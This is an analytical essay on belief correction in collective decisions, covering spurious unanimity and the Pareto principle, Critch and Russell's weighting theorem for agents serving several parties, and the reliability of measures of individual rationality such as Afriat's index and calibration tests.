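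The referendum models involve the same choice. Ahlstrom-Vij prefers not to hold authoritarian attitudes fixed, because people who become informed early in life may be less likely to develop them. On that view, the lower estimate of 51.9% wrongly preserves an effect of ignorance. But someone who thinks these attitudes are part of who a voter is would say the higher estimates change the voter's values. Statistical fit can't settle this disagreement, and Ahlstrom-Vij deliberately excludes some characteristics that predict votes very well. Averaging the models, as he suggests, gives about 54%, which is a compromise between two views of what to preserve.

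Another approach is to inform people and then ask them again. In deliberative polling, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers give a representative sample of people good information and observe how their preferences change. This relies less on guesses about what uninformed people would want if they were informed. Althaus objects that a few days isn't long enough to acquire the background knowledge and habits of thought of well-informed people.

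Deliberative polls could still be useful for checking a model's predictions, particularly in a group like X where few people are informed. To separate beliefs from values, the organisers would need to ask participants, before and after deliberation, how likely they think each outcome is and how much they care about it. If only a person's probabilities change, the organisers can use the new ones and keep the person's values. If the values change too, the organisers can ask the person which set to use.

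## What becomes of unanimous agreement when beliefs are corrected?

Correcting beliefs reversed a 4 to 1 majority in the flood barrier vote, and it can reverse a unanimous vote too. If all five residents had misread the gauge and put the probability of a flood at 0.02, they would all have voted against the barrier. At the correct probability of 0.2, they would pass it by 3 to 2. This violates the Pareto principle, the principle that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. Anyone who proposes to correct beliefs therefore has to explain when a group may overrule all of its members.

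These residents all make the same mistake. Theorists have written more about cases in which people agree on an option only because their beliefs conflict.

### A bet that both people want

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, describe a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson. Joe thought there was a 90% chance that a pillow had a natural filling, while Bob thought there was a 10% chance. They agreed that the loser would pay the winner $100. They could settle the bet only by cutting the pillow open, which would destroy it, and the winner would then spend $50 on a new one. Joe expected to gain

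0.9 × ($100 − $50) − 0.1 × $100 = $35,

and Bob expected to gain the same amount, because he was equally confident of the opposite. Both men preferred the bet to no bet, so the Pareto principle recommends it.

If both men held the same probability *p* that the filling was natural, Joe would expect to gain 150*p* − 100 dollars and Bob 50 − 150*p* dollars. Joe would want the bet only if *p* were above 2/3, and Bob only if it were below 1/3. Their expected gains add up to −$50 at every value of *p*, because the $100 only changes hands and the pillow is lost. A planner who assigned both men the same probability, right or wrong, and cared equally about their money would call off the bet.

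The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. It can also affect the choice of a voting rule. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), some people want to pass an amendment and others want to block it, but each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters agree with it. Both sides therefore support a two-thirds rule, and at least one of them is wrong about what the rule will do.

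### Why the group cannot respect every agreement

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved that this problem has no general solution if the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on their values. They also required the group to accept any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an option when, in the members' own judgment, another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. A procedure can meet all of these conditions only if it is dictatorial about beliefs, meaning that the group always adopts the beliefs of one particular person.

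A variant of the pillow bet shows where the conflict comes from. Joe and Bob can now check the filling without damaging the pillow. Whoever is right will gain 1 unit of value, and whoever is wrong will lose 8. Each man is 90% sure he is right, so each expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1 and wants the bet. If the group puts the probability of a natural filling at *q*, it values the bet at *q* − 8(1 − *q*) for Joe and (1 − *q*) − 8*q* for Bob. Both figures are negative whenever *q* is between 1/9 and 8/9. A group that adds up the two men's values must then reject the bet, however it weights them.

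Raising the penalty from 8 towards 9 keeps both men willing to bet, but widens this range until it covers every probability between 0.1 and 0.9. A group belief above 0.9 or below 0.1 also fails, because if the two men had identical values, the group would sometimes accept a gamble that both thought too risky. That leaves only Joe's belief or Bob's. The group can't choose a different compromise for each bet, because its belief must not depend on what the members have at stake.

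Adopting Joe's belief still doesn't let the group respect both men's values. At *q* = 0.9, the bet with a penalty of 8 is worth 0.1 to Joe and −7.1 to Bob, so the group accepts it only if Joe's values have more than 71 times the weight of Bob's. With a penalty of 8.9, the ratio must exceed 791. The required ratio grows without limit as the penalty approaches 9, so the group can accept every bet with a penalty below 9 only if it gives Bob's values zero weight. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, summarises a 1995 theorem by Mongin to this effect: under the full Pareto principle, society's preferences must match one person's unless everyone has the same beliefs or the same values.

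Relaxing the demands on society's reasoning may not help much. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) lets society account for individual beliefs more flexibly, but still finds it difficult to satisfy the Pareto principle without ignoring some people. Belief correction is designed to treat beliefs and values separately, so a process that uses it to count everyone's values must give up the full Pareto principle.

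### Why spurious agreement carries little weight

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that giving up the full Pareto principle is no great loss. His example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to end their old way of life. The others want it because they expect it to bring a little convenience and leave that way of life intact. Everyone supports the bridge, but each group would oppose it if they accepted the other's forecast.

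Mongin starts from the claim that an observer needs a reason to rank one option above another. A bare preference isn't enough, because it may reflect only a taste or leave out important consequences. The observer therefore has to rely on people's reasons for their preferences. In the bridge case those reasons conflict, so people's agreement doesn't show whether the bridge is a good idea.

This argument doesn't depend on anyone being irrational. Joe and Bob may each have updated perfectly from different starting beliefs. A designer can therefore overrule a spurious agreement without a rationality score and without concluding that anyone reasoned badly.

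Economists in what Mongin calls the ex post school would combine people's values with the observer's own probabilities. They apply the Pareto principle only to outcomes, or to choices where everyone agrees on the probabilities. This is close to belief correction. Mongin complains that its members say little about how the observer should choose those probabilities.

He also endorses a deeper objection, that outcomes are never final. A flooded house is bad partly because of what the owner expects to happen next, such as whether the insurer will pay, so the figure for D's flood loss may itself reflect mistaken beliefs. A designer can correct those too, but has to stop at some point and treat what remains as value.

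Even agreement under certainty can be spurious. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor better off. One group wants the first effect more than it dislikes the second, and the other wants the second more than it dislikes the first, so both support the bridge. Correcting their beliefs would change nothing. Mongin thinks the observer should not simply endorse this agreement either. That is harder to accept, because neither group is mistaken about what it will get, and people often make good bargains for different reasons.

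### Three narrower principles

The most direct repair is to respect unanimity only when people's beliefs agree about the options in question. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, showed that this restriction removes the impossibility. Society's probabilities then become a weighted average of individual probabilities, and its values a weighted sum of individual values. The restriction doesn't determine the weights, so a designer can give a poor reasoner's beliefs low weight and their values full weight. Brandl adds conditions that make both sets of weights equal.

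When new evidence arrives, though, the result of averaging can depend on whether the group averages before or after updating. Suppose one resident puts the probability of a flood at 0.1 and another at 0.5, and both then see a gauge reading that is 2.25 times as likely if a flood is coming as if it isn't. Averaging first and then updating gives 0.49, but updating first and then averaging gives 0.45. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that a group that must also update correctly has to combine beliefs geometrically, though it can still add up values. With equal weights, the group takes the geometric mean of the two residents' odds, which gives a probability of 0.43 in either order.

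Agreement on beliefs can also mislead. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn in which 10 of the 100 balls are white, look at it privately and put it back. Both report a 10% chance that the number of white balls drawn is even. Only someone who drew a white ball would say this, so an observer who hears both reports knows that both balls were white and the number is therefore even. Yet any average of their beliefs is 10%. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) similarly objects that the restricted principle can require a choice that everyone would reject after pooling what they know. Designers should therefore ask people what they have seen as well as how likely they think an outcome is.

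*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a smaller change. People's beliefs may differ, but society should accept their unanimous preference only if they would all still prefer the same option under some single shared belief. In one example, a computer scientist has an idea for a company that would make $10 million if it succeeded and lose $1 million if it failed. She puts the chance of success at 0.9 but can't face the risk. An investor puts it at only 0.3, but offers to cover any loss in return for half the profit. The founder risks nothing, and the investor would gain on average at any probability above 1/6, so both would still want the deal if they agreed on any such probability.

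The pillow bet fails this test, but the principle doesn't rank it below no bet, because both men prefer to bet given their own beliefs. The test has the practical advantage that people can apply it without knowing anyone's beliefs. It requires only that some belief could justify the choice for everyone, given their values.

Brunnermeier and his co-authors go further with a belief-neutral criterion. A planner evaluates each option using every belief that lies between the individuals' beliefs, applying the same belief to everyone each time. The planner ranks one option above another if it does at least as well under all of these beliefs and better under some. The criterion therefore ranks not betting above the pillow bet. Because it ignores how people evaluate the options under their own beliefs, Brunnermeier and his co-authors require the planner to be sure that some of those beliefs are distorted.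 They suggest asking the bettors for their reasons, since two people who enjoy the bet enough might reasonably sacrifice a pillow.

The criterion gives no answer when the sign of the total expected gain depends on whose belief is used. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 90% chance that the pillow is poisonous. He would gain $100 from discovering that it is, but lose $50 on a new pillow if it isn't. The total expected gain is −$35 under Joe's belief and $85 under Bob's. The table shows how each rule compares the three proposals with doing nothing, assuming that money measures value and the averaging rule uses equal weights.

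| Rule | Pillow bet | Company | Poisonous pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Pareto principle | For | For | For |
| Average beliefs and add up values | Against | For | For |
| No-betting Pareto | No ranking | For | No ranking |
| Belief-neutral criterion | Against | For | No ranking |

Averaging gives an answer in all three cases, but it supports cutting open the poisonous pillow only because the average belief is 0.5. Cutting it open has a positive total expected gain when the probability that the pillow is harmless is below 2/3, so putting most of the weight on Joe's belief would reverse the answer. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise planners not to intervene when their criterion gives no answer, which here would let the bet go ahead.

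None of these three principles would help the five residents who all put the probability of a flood at 0.02. Because they agree on the probability, their vote against the barrier stands under every rule in the table. The town needs evidence from outside the group to correct a shared mistake.

One exception is when people agree on a statistic but each thinks it doesn't apply to them. In another example from Brunnermeier and colleagues, drivers know the average accident rate, but each expects the accidents to happen to someone else. The planner can set aside beliefs that don't match the known average and use the rest to judge whether to require everyone to wear a seat belt.

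### When people are unsure of the probabilities

Giving everyone the same information doesn't always remove spurious agreement, because the best available evidence may support a range of probabilities. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, consider people who call one option at least as good as another only if that holds at every probability in their range. They study a principle that also respects shared doubt, by which society shouldn't call X at least as good as Y if nobody is willing to.

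In their example, Ann and Bob both think the probability of a certain state is between 0.2 and 0.8. A reform would give Ann 30 in that state and −70 otherwise, and Bob the reverse, while the status quo gives both of them 0. At a probability of 0.8, Ann expects to gain 10 from the reform, so she won't call the status quo at least as good. Bob won't either, because he expects to gain 10 at a probability of 0.2. The principle therefore stops society from calling the status quo at least as good. Yet the reform leaves them 40 worse off in total in either state. Ann and Bob rely on different parts of the same range of probabilities.

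Kurata and Nakamura require society to respect unanimous agreement only when people also agree in how they value the outcomes. Whichever plausible probability is taken from each person, society's own range must then include at least one weighted average of those probabilities. A designer who follows this rule can't keep one person's favourite estimate and discard the rest.

*Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) models a planner who wants policies to work well even if people's beliefs are wrong. Under a Pareto principle limited to shared tastes, the planner may adopt any individual's belief or a mixture of them, but ends up adopting one person's, partly because the planner distrusts mixtures, which may not describe any real process. A designer who is willing to average forecasts need not accept this result.

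Mudekereza restores averaging under stricter conditions, including that people's values differ and their ranges of belief overlap somewhat. The planner then gives more weight to people with narrower ranges, out of respect for their confidence. This would be a poor rule for a process meant to discount bad reasoning, because overconfident people also give narrow ranges.

### Keeping the full Pareto principle

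Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, take the opposite approach. They keep the full Pareto principle, judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs, and work out what an agent acting for several parties, such as a company, a robot or another AI system, would have to do.

Suppose there are two parties, and they choose a plan that says what the agent will do after each possible observation. Let *V*_1 be the value that the first party expects from a plan under its own beliefs, and *V*_2 the value that the second expects. If the agent can also choose between plans at random, every Pareto-optimal plan maximises

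*w*_1 × *V*_1 + *w*_2 × *V*_2

for some starting weights *w*_1 and *w*_2. Each party's expected value is an average over what the agent might observe. If the parties give an observation *o* probabilities of *P*_1(*o*) and *P*_2(*o*), then *o* contributes

*w*_1 × *P*_1(*o*) × *V*_1(*o*) + *w*_2 × *P*_2(*o*) × *V*_2(*o*)

to the total, where *V*_1(*o*) and *V*_2(*o*) are the values they expect if *o* occurs. What the agent does after seeing *o* affects only this part of the total, so the best plan makes this part as large as possible. After *o*, the agent therefore gives the parties weights in the ratio *w*_1 × *P*_1(*o*) to *w*_2 × *P*_2(*o*).

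Suppose the parties start with equal weights, and the first assigns a probability of 0.9 to what happens while the second assigns it 0.3. Multiplying each party's weight by its probability gives 0.45 and 0.15, which rescale to weights of 0.75 and 0.25. After three such observations, the weights are in the ratio 0.9³ to 0.3³, or 27 to 1, which makes them about 0.96 and 0.04. After ten, the ratio is 59,049 to 1, which in practice excludes the second party. If the parties had the same beliefs, the weights would never change, and the agent would maximise a fixed weighted sum of their values, as in Harsanyi's theory.

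This amounts to weighting people's values by how reliably they predict, although nobody imposed the weights. Log-odds weights for factual questions reduce a poor predictor's influence on what the group believes, whereas these weights reduce how much the agent does to give the poor predictor what they want.

Critch and Russell illustrate the result with a cake. Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them and half a cake 20. If they bet the cake on its color, with Alice getting all of it if it is red and Bob if it is green, each expects 27, so both prefer the bet to sharing. But sharing produces a total value of 40 and the bet only 30. As with the pillow, no single probability of red would lead both to prefer the bet, because Alice would need it to be above 2/3 and Bob would need it to be below 1/3. The agreement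 that makes the weights diverge is spurious in Mongin's sense.

### Does consent justify the shift?

Suppose two residents of the flood town, A and D, share a machine that will decide whose house to repair first after bad weather. A believes the probability of a flood is 0.2, which is correct, and D believes it is 0.02. They start with equal weights. If a flood comes, A's weight rises to 0.91 and D's falls to 0.09. If it doesn't, D's weight rises to 0.55. Each expects an average weight of 0.54 under their own beliefs, so both think they have gained by agreeing. At the correct probability, D's average weight is only 0.46, and D loses most of their starting weight when there is a flood to recover from.

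The case for accepting this is that D agreed to it. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, a longer, earlier version of the argument, Critch (2017) compares the shift to settling a bet and notes that parties who refuse such terms pass up a plan that both consider better. People make binding agreements based on forecasts that turn out wrong, and an authority that cancelled every such agreement would leave them little control over their own affairs. Mongin separates the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that a decision is legitimate because the people made it. An agreement could therefore bind D even if the preferences behind it were a poor guide to what is best.

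This defence is strongest if neither party has reasoned badly, because each then has an informed reason to accept the bet. Critch and Russell assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and have finished revising their own in response. But D could meet that condition by stubbornly ignoring what A thinks, so meeting it doesn't show that their difference of opinion is reasonable.

D's consent also came from misreading the gauge, the kind of error an idealised preference process is meant to correct. If D assigned floods a probability of 0.2, as A does, D would have no reason to bet on them and the weights would stay equal. A designer who corrects D's beliefs when estimating what D wants can't consistently rely on the uncorrected beliefs to show that D agreed to have less say.

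The stakes are also higher for D than for Joe and Bob, who could each lose only $100, because D's loss of priority affects every later decision the machine makes. The parties could limit the risk by setting a minimum weight for each of them. They would each give up some of their expected gain from the bet, but the minimum would protect whoever turns out to be wrong. It might also make the agreement last longer. Critch and Russell point out that the benefits depend on the parties still honouring the contract after the agent has settled its bets, and someone left with a weight of 0.04 has little reason to do so.

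Critch also considers reading each party's weight as the probability that the party is right about both the world and what is worth pursuing. D's bad forecast would then be evidence against D's values. But Critch calls this link between forecasts and values a fiction that comes from the mathematics.

The appeal to consent is even weaker when nobody has agreed to anything. Two companies that build a machine together can negotiate a contract over it, but no such contract exists when a process estimates what a whole population would want. Critch and Russell's theorem shows what the agent must do if the parties insist on Pareto optimality under their present beliefs, but not that people who reason badly have agreed to that standard or would agree to it if they reasoned well.

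## How much does the result depend on how irrationality is measured?

Someone has to decide that D misread the gauge before a process can remove D's vote, give it less weight or correct the belief behind it. Researchers judge reasoning by how people update on evidence, how well their probability estimates match what happens, how consistently they choose, and how often they agree with others. A person can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and can get a different score on the same test a few minutes later.

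### Updating on evidence

D's final belief of 0.02 was a mistake because D started at 0.1, but it would have been correct if D had started at 0.009. Researchers therefore need to know a person's starting belief to judge how well they updated it. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which was 2.25 for the gauge reading.

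The economist David Grether used this form of the rule to measure errors in 1980. In experiments of this type, participants learn the starting probability and the likelihood ratio, for instance from the numbers of coloured balls in two containers. The researcher then fits

ln(final odds) = *a* + *c* × ln(likelihood ratio) + *d* × ln(starting odds).

A perfect updater has *a* = 0 and *c* = *d* = 1. In a 2019 review of errors in probabilistic reasoning, Daniel Benjamin found that *c* and *d* are typically below 1, so people tend to respond too little to both the evidence and the starting probability.

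One answer can't show which error a person made. With *a* at 0, D's fall from 0.1 to 0.02 fits a *d* of 1 and a *c* of −2.1, in which case D read the gauge backwards, but it fits a *c* of 1 and a *d* of 2.1 equally well, in which case D read it correctly but gave the rarity of floods twice the weight it deserved.

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know the likelihood ratio either. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin proposed a test in 2021 that needs only a record of how someone's belief changed. It measures uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the person assigns to an event. If the person starts with accurate beliefs and updates them correctly, the squared changes in their belief must add up, on average, to the fall in their uncertainty.

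Suppose a resident starts every spring believing that the chance of a flood is 0.1, and knows by the end whether there was one. Uncertainty falls from 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to 0. If the resident's belief changes only at the end, the average squared change is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, which equals the fall in uncertainty, as it should. If a neighbour's belief also swings from 0.1 to 0.5 and back each spring, the swings add 2 × 0.4² = 0.32 to the squared changes, and the neighbour is clearly overreacting.

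The resident in this example passes the test despite ignoring every gauge reading. Someone in the same town who starts at 0.009 would fail even if they responded correctly to everything they saw, because the average squared change would be 0.098 and the fall in uncertainty only 0.009. The test also needs data from many springs, because even the resident who passes has a squared change of 0.81 in any spring with a flood.

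### Calibration and coherence

Calibration can be measured without knowing people's starting beliefs, because it compares their stated probabilities with outcomes. But if a town floods in one spring out of ten, someone who gives a 10% chance of a flood every spring is perfectly calibrated even if they never check the river.

The score also depends on which questions the test uses. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* describes evidence that people's apparent overconfidence often shrinks or disappears when researchers sample questions at random from a natural environment, instead of using questions chosen by question writers, who tend to pick tricky exceptions. A town that tested its residents with trick questions would classify more of them as poor reasoners than if it used ordinary ones.

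A short test can't measure calibration precisely. Someone whose 50% ranges contain the truth half the time will still get fewer than four or more than six hits on a ten-question test about a third of the time. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, cite an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 between calibrations would take 1,546 judgements. Bolger and Rowe also thought ten seed questions were too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated. The professional panels that Colson and Cooke analysed used 7 to 17 seed questions.

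Another approach is to check whether a person's probabilities are coherent, meaning consistent with one another. This can be done before the outcome is known. If someone assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to three mutually exclusive outcomes, one of which must happen, at least one of the probabilities is wrong because they add up to more than 1.

Coherence is useful as a score only if coherent people also tend to be accurate, and earlier studies mostly found little or no connection. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (Zhu, Newall and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 45 poker novices, 37 amateurs and 186 experts, who estimated how often various three-card combinations would occur and did the same for coloured balls in a mathematically identical task. Accurate answers are automatically coherent, so the researchers compared coherence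 on one set of questions with accuracy on another. Of the 30 correlations in each group, 25 were significantly positive for novices, 16 for amateurs and 27 for experts, and none were significantly negative. Zhu and colleagues argue that some earlier studies missed the link because it was too weak for them to detect.

Research on forecasters suggests the same. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) found that "superforecasters", the most accurate 2% of participants in large geopolitical forecasting tournaments, matched or beat ordinary forecasters and undergraduates on tests of coherence, consistency and the ability to distinguish between cases. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that a one-hour test explained 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy, and that Bayesian reasoning and sensitivity to base rates predicted accuracy even after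 controlling for general intelligence.

These results support using such tests to weight people's forecasts. Mellers and colleagues cite studies in which weighting people by coherence made the combined forecast over 30% more accurate than a simple average. Quick substitutes are less reliable. Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, correlated modestly with better Bayesian reasoning in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, but *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* cites two studies that found no link.

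### Consistency of choice

Economists often judge people by their choices instead of their stated probabilities. The most common measure is an index Sydney Afriat proposed in 1972. Suppose a shopper buys 4 kilos of meat and 2 of vegetables in January, when meat costs 2 a kilo and vegetables cost 1. In February the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys 2 kilos of meat and 4 of vegetables. The shopper spends 10 each month, but the other month's basket would have cost only 8. The January choice implies that the shopper prefers the January basket, and the February choice implies the opposite. Afriat's index is 0.8 here, because the contradiction disappears only if we ignore alternatives that were up to 20% cheaper. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

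The index doesn't test whether people's beliefs are true. Someone who is certain that floods never happen, and always chooses accordingly, can score 1. The shopper might score 0.8 because they had guests in January who liked meat. In an early draft of their 2014 study linking the index to household wealth, Choi, Kariv and colleagues identify the basic difficulty of distinguishing worse decisions from differences in preferences, information, beliefs or constraints.

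*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two years of meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain with 22 choices the same customers made about how to divide money between two risky accounts. Another 302 customers did the risky-accounts task, a task about sharing money with a stranger, and a food-buying task. In *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements* (Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues, 2022), people repeated a task about sharing money with a friend and saw it in three visual formats. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) compared consistency with scores on a test of cognitive ability.

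| Comparison | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Four consistency indices, same choices | 0.81 on average | Chen and colleagues |
| Afriat's index, gambling and sharing | 0.41 | Chen and colleagues |
| Afriat's index, gambling and food task | 0.31 | Chen and colleagues |
| Afriat's index, sharing and food task | 0.25 | Chen and colleagues |
| Afriat's index, gambling and supermarket | About 0 | Chen and colleagues |
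| Afriat's index, same task repeated | 0.28 to 0.63 | Nitsch and colleagues |
| Afriat's index, same task in different formats | 0.07 to 0.41 | Nitsch and colleagues |
| Share of consistent choices and cognitive ability | 0.12 | *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* |

The choice of index matters less than the choice of task. A person who looked irrational in the gambling task was no more likely than anyone else to look irrational in the supermarket, whichever index the researchers used.

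Noise could explain part of this. A statistical test distinguished 77% of the 1,055 people from random choosers in the gambling task, but only 23% in the supermarket. Supermarket scores from different years correlated at only 0.11 to 0.19. If the gambling score has a reliability of 0.5 and the supermarket score 0.15, even a perfect underlying relationship would produce a correlation of only about 0.27. The result is good evidence against a strong general ability to choose consistently, but it can't rule out a weak one.

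Nitsch and colleagues also reanalysed published data. When they split each person's choices in Choi's 2014 data into two halves, reliability was 0.50 for Afriat's index but only 0.16 for an index that measures the largest share of a person's choices that are consistent with each other. They attribute the low reliability mainly to small differences between people rather than to large errors in each score. If nearly everyone scores between 0.9 and 1, a small slip can move someone a long way down the ranking. Afriat's index is also vulnerable to a single bad choice, because it depends only on the worst contradiction. In *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency*, the correlation between two sets of choices was −0.03 for Afriat's index, compared with 0.30 and 0.35 for two other indices.

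### Agreement with the majority

A process that can't check answers could score people by how often they agree with everyone else. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, simulated a rule of this kind that a company had used for labelling products. Each labeller starts with a weight of 1, gains 0.1 for agreeing with the weighted majority and loses 0.1 for disagreeing. Weights stay between 0 and 2.

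The simulation had five experts who were right 85% to 97% of the time, five mediocre labellers who were right 58% to 72% of the time, and two who were right no more than half the time. The median final weight was 2, the maximum, for both experts and mediocre labellers. A labeller who agrees with the majority 60% of the time gains 0.02 per item on average, so they reach the maximum after about 50 items. An expert who agrees 90% of the time reaches it after about 13, but their weight can't rise any further.

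With three votes per item, even the two worst labellers had a median weight of 1.9, because the majority was wrong on a fifth of the items and each labeller cast a third of the votes on any item they labelled. Weighting the votes did not improve on equal voting. With seven votes per item, the worst labellers' median weight fell to 0.4, and accuracy rose by about two percentage points.

A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 beat equal voting by six to seven points among simulated labellers who made their mistakes independently. It uses its estimates of the right answers to improve its estimates of each person's error rates, and vice versa, so good labellers can keep gaining influence. Real groups who share a misconception would be a harder test for either method.

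As with the log-odds weights, agreement is a much worse measure when people have different interests. Under Beskorovainyi's rule, the three night workers in the bus example would each lose 0.1 in weight every time the six day workers outvoted them. After ten such votes they would have no weight left, even if they always voted correctly for their own interests.

### Separating values from mistakes

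Correcting a person's beliefs requires dividing a preference into a belief to replace and a value to keep, which a score alone doesn't do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't provide this division either. They describe a person as a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and reasoning errors. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects them, because a planner could produce that behaviour regardless of what the person values.

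For example, D may want a dry house and have misread the gauge. D may instead have read it correctly but stand to lose less than 50 in a flood. D could even want the house to flood and have voted rationally. Watching D make more decisions doesn't show which explanation is right, because an observer can extend each one to fit whatever D does next.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't help to choose the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do with this kind of problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd: the person wants nothing and just behaves this way, wants to do exactly what they do, or wants the opposite of everything they do and always picks the worst option. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of almost the same length that reverses both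 the person's values and the way they plan. For example, if the sensible explanation is that someone pursues their goals fairly well, the reversed one is that they have the opposite goals and consistently work against them.

They also conjecture, with informal arguments, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify the size of every bias. The proof that we can't use simplicity to tell a person's values from their exact opposite doesn't depend on this conjecture.

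People still judge each other's mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Machine learning researchers commonly assume that people choose options they value more highly more often, as in the logit model. This works poorly when someone repeats the same mistake, because the model treats the repetition as a strong preference. Other researchers assume a specific bias, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and estimate its size and the person's values together.

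*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a machine can imitate someone without inferring their true preferences. A wrong assumption therefore matters when the machine has to find out what the person wants, as it does in belief correction.

Asking D for a probability and a flood loss is the most practical solution. It still assumes that D's answers mean what they seem to mean, but people assume this whenever they talk to each other. Judgements about what is reasonable are less reliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that these judgements vary between cultures, and that some people changed their minds about which answer was rational after hearing an argument for one of them.

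Cutoffs and weights depend on similar judgements, which can also be wrong. In the think-aloud study of a choice experiment, some people failed standard tests even though they had sensible reasons for their choices. But a wrong judgement does more harm under belief correction. Suppose D would lose only 40 in a flood, so that voting no was right. If the correction assumed a loss of 100 and a misread gauge, it would change D's vote to a yes and count it at full weight. A cutoff would only have removed the vote, and a reliability weight would only have reduced its influence.

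### How errors affect each treatment

Suppose a resident's true rationality score is 0.52 and the cutoff is 0.5. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the resident will score below the cutoff and lose the whole vote 42% of the time. If the resident's vote is instead weighted by the measured score, the weight will usually be between 0.42 and 0.62. Reducing the chance of wrongful exclusion below 5% would take the average of 68 independent tests.

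An unreliable test can put many people in this position. If normally distributed scores on two occasions have a correlation of 0.5 and the cutoff removes the lowest tenth, only about a third of the people removed the first time would be removed again. If two measures are uncorrelated, like those from the gambling task and the supermarket, only a tenth of the people removed by one would also be removed by the other, as expected by chance. The choice of statistical assumptions can also move people across the cutoff, as it did for about 100 experts in Calleo's re-analysis of 45 studies.

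A steep graded weight loses much of its advantage when scores are measured with error. Near 50%, the log-odds weight changes about four times as fast as the score, so someone whose true score is 0.52 but whose measured score is 0.62 gets a weight of 0.49 instead of 0.08.

With graded weights, the tally changes gradually as the measured weight changes, but the winner can still change abruptly. Suppose the yes side has a total weight of 10 and the no side has 9.5 without this resident, who votes no. With the resident's true weight of 0.52, the no side wins by 10.02 to 10. The yes side wrongly wins if the measured weight is below 0.5, which happens 42% of the time. A cutoff would give the wrong winner equally often, because the no side wins by 10.5 to 10 if the cutoff includes the resident and loses by 10 to 9.5 if it doesn't.

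If the yes side had 9.8 instead, the graded weight would give the wrong winner only about 1% of the time, while the cutoff would still do so 42% of the time. Graded weights therefore fail in a narrower range of close votes. Removing the jump completely would require a divisible decision, such as splitting a budget in proportion to the weights.

Belief correction can avoid misclassifying people by using the same probability for everyone. Residents who already hold that probability are unaffected, so nobody needs a rationality score. But an error in the probability affects everyone at once, which is why the result of the barrier vote depended on how the town weighted its forecasters. Errors in measuring each person's flood loss are more likely to cancel out. If the process corrects only people who fail a rationality test, misclassification becomes a problem again.

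### Errors that come from the interviewer

Errors don't cancel out if they share a cause. *Logical inconsistencies in time trade-off valuation of EQ-5D-5L health states* examined interviews in which 1,296 people in five Chinese cities each valued ten health states. Each city had four interviewers. Forty-four percent of respondents valued at least one state above a logically better one.

The number of people counted as seriously inconsistent depended on the definition. In the sample, 126 people misordered more than 10% of the pairs that had a logical order, 248 gave misordered values that differed by more than 0.2 on average, and 413 misordered states that were far apart in severity. Only 74 people met all three conditions. Excluding seriously inconsistent people could therefore have removed anywhere from 6% to 32% of the sample.

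Consistency also varied by interviewer. After the researchers adjusted for differences between respondents and interviews, one interviewer's ratio of severely inconsistent to fully consistent respondents was 7.3 times that of the interviewer with the median level of inconsistency, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 28). But interviewers in general also got more consistent answers as they gained experience and when they spent longer on the practice example. Some of the inconsistency that would lower a respondent's rationality score seems to have come from poor explanations of the task.

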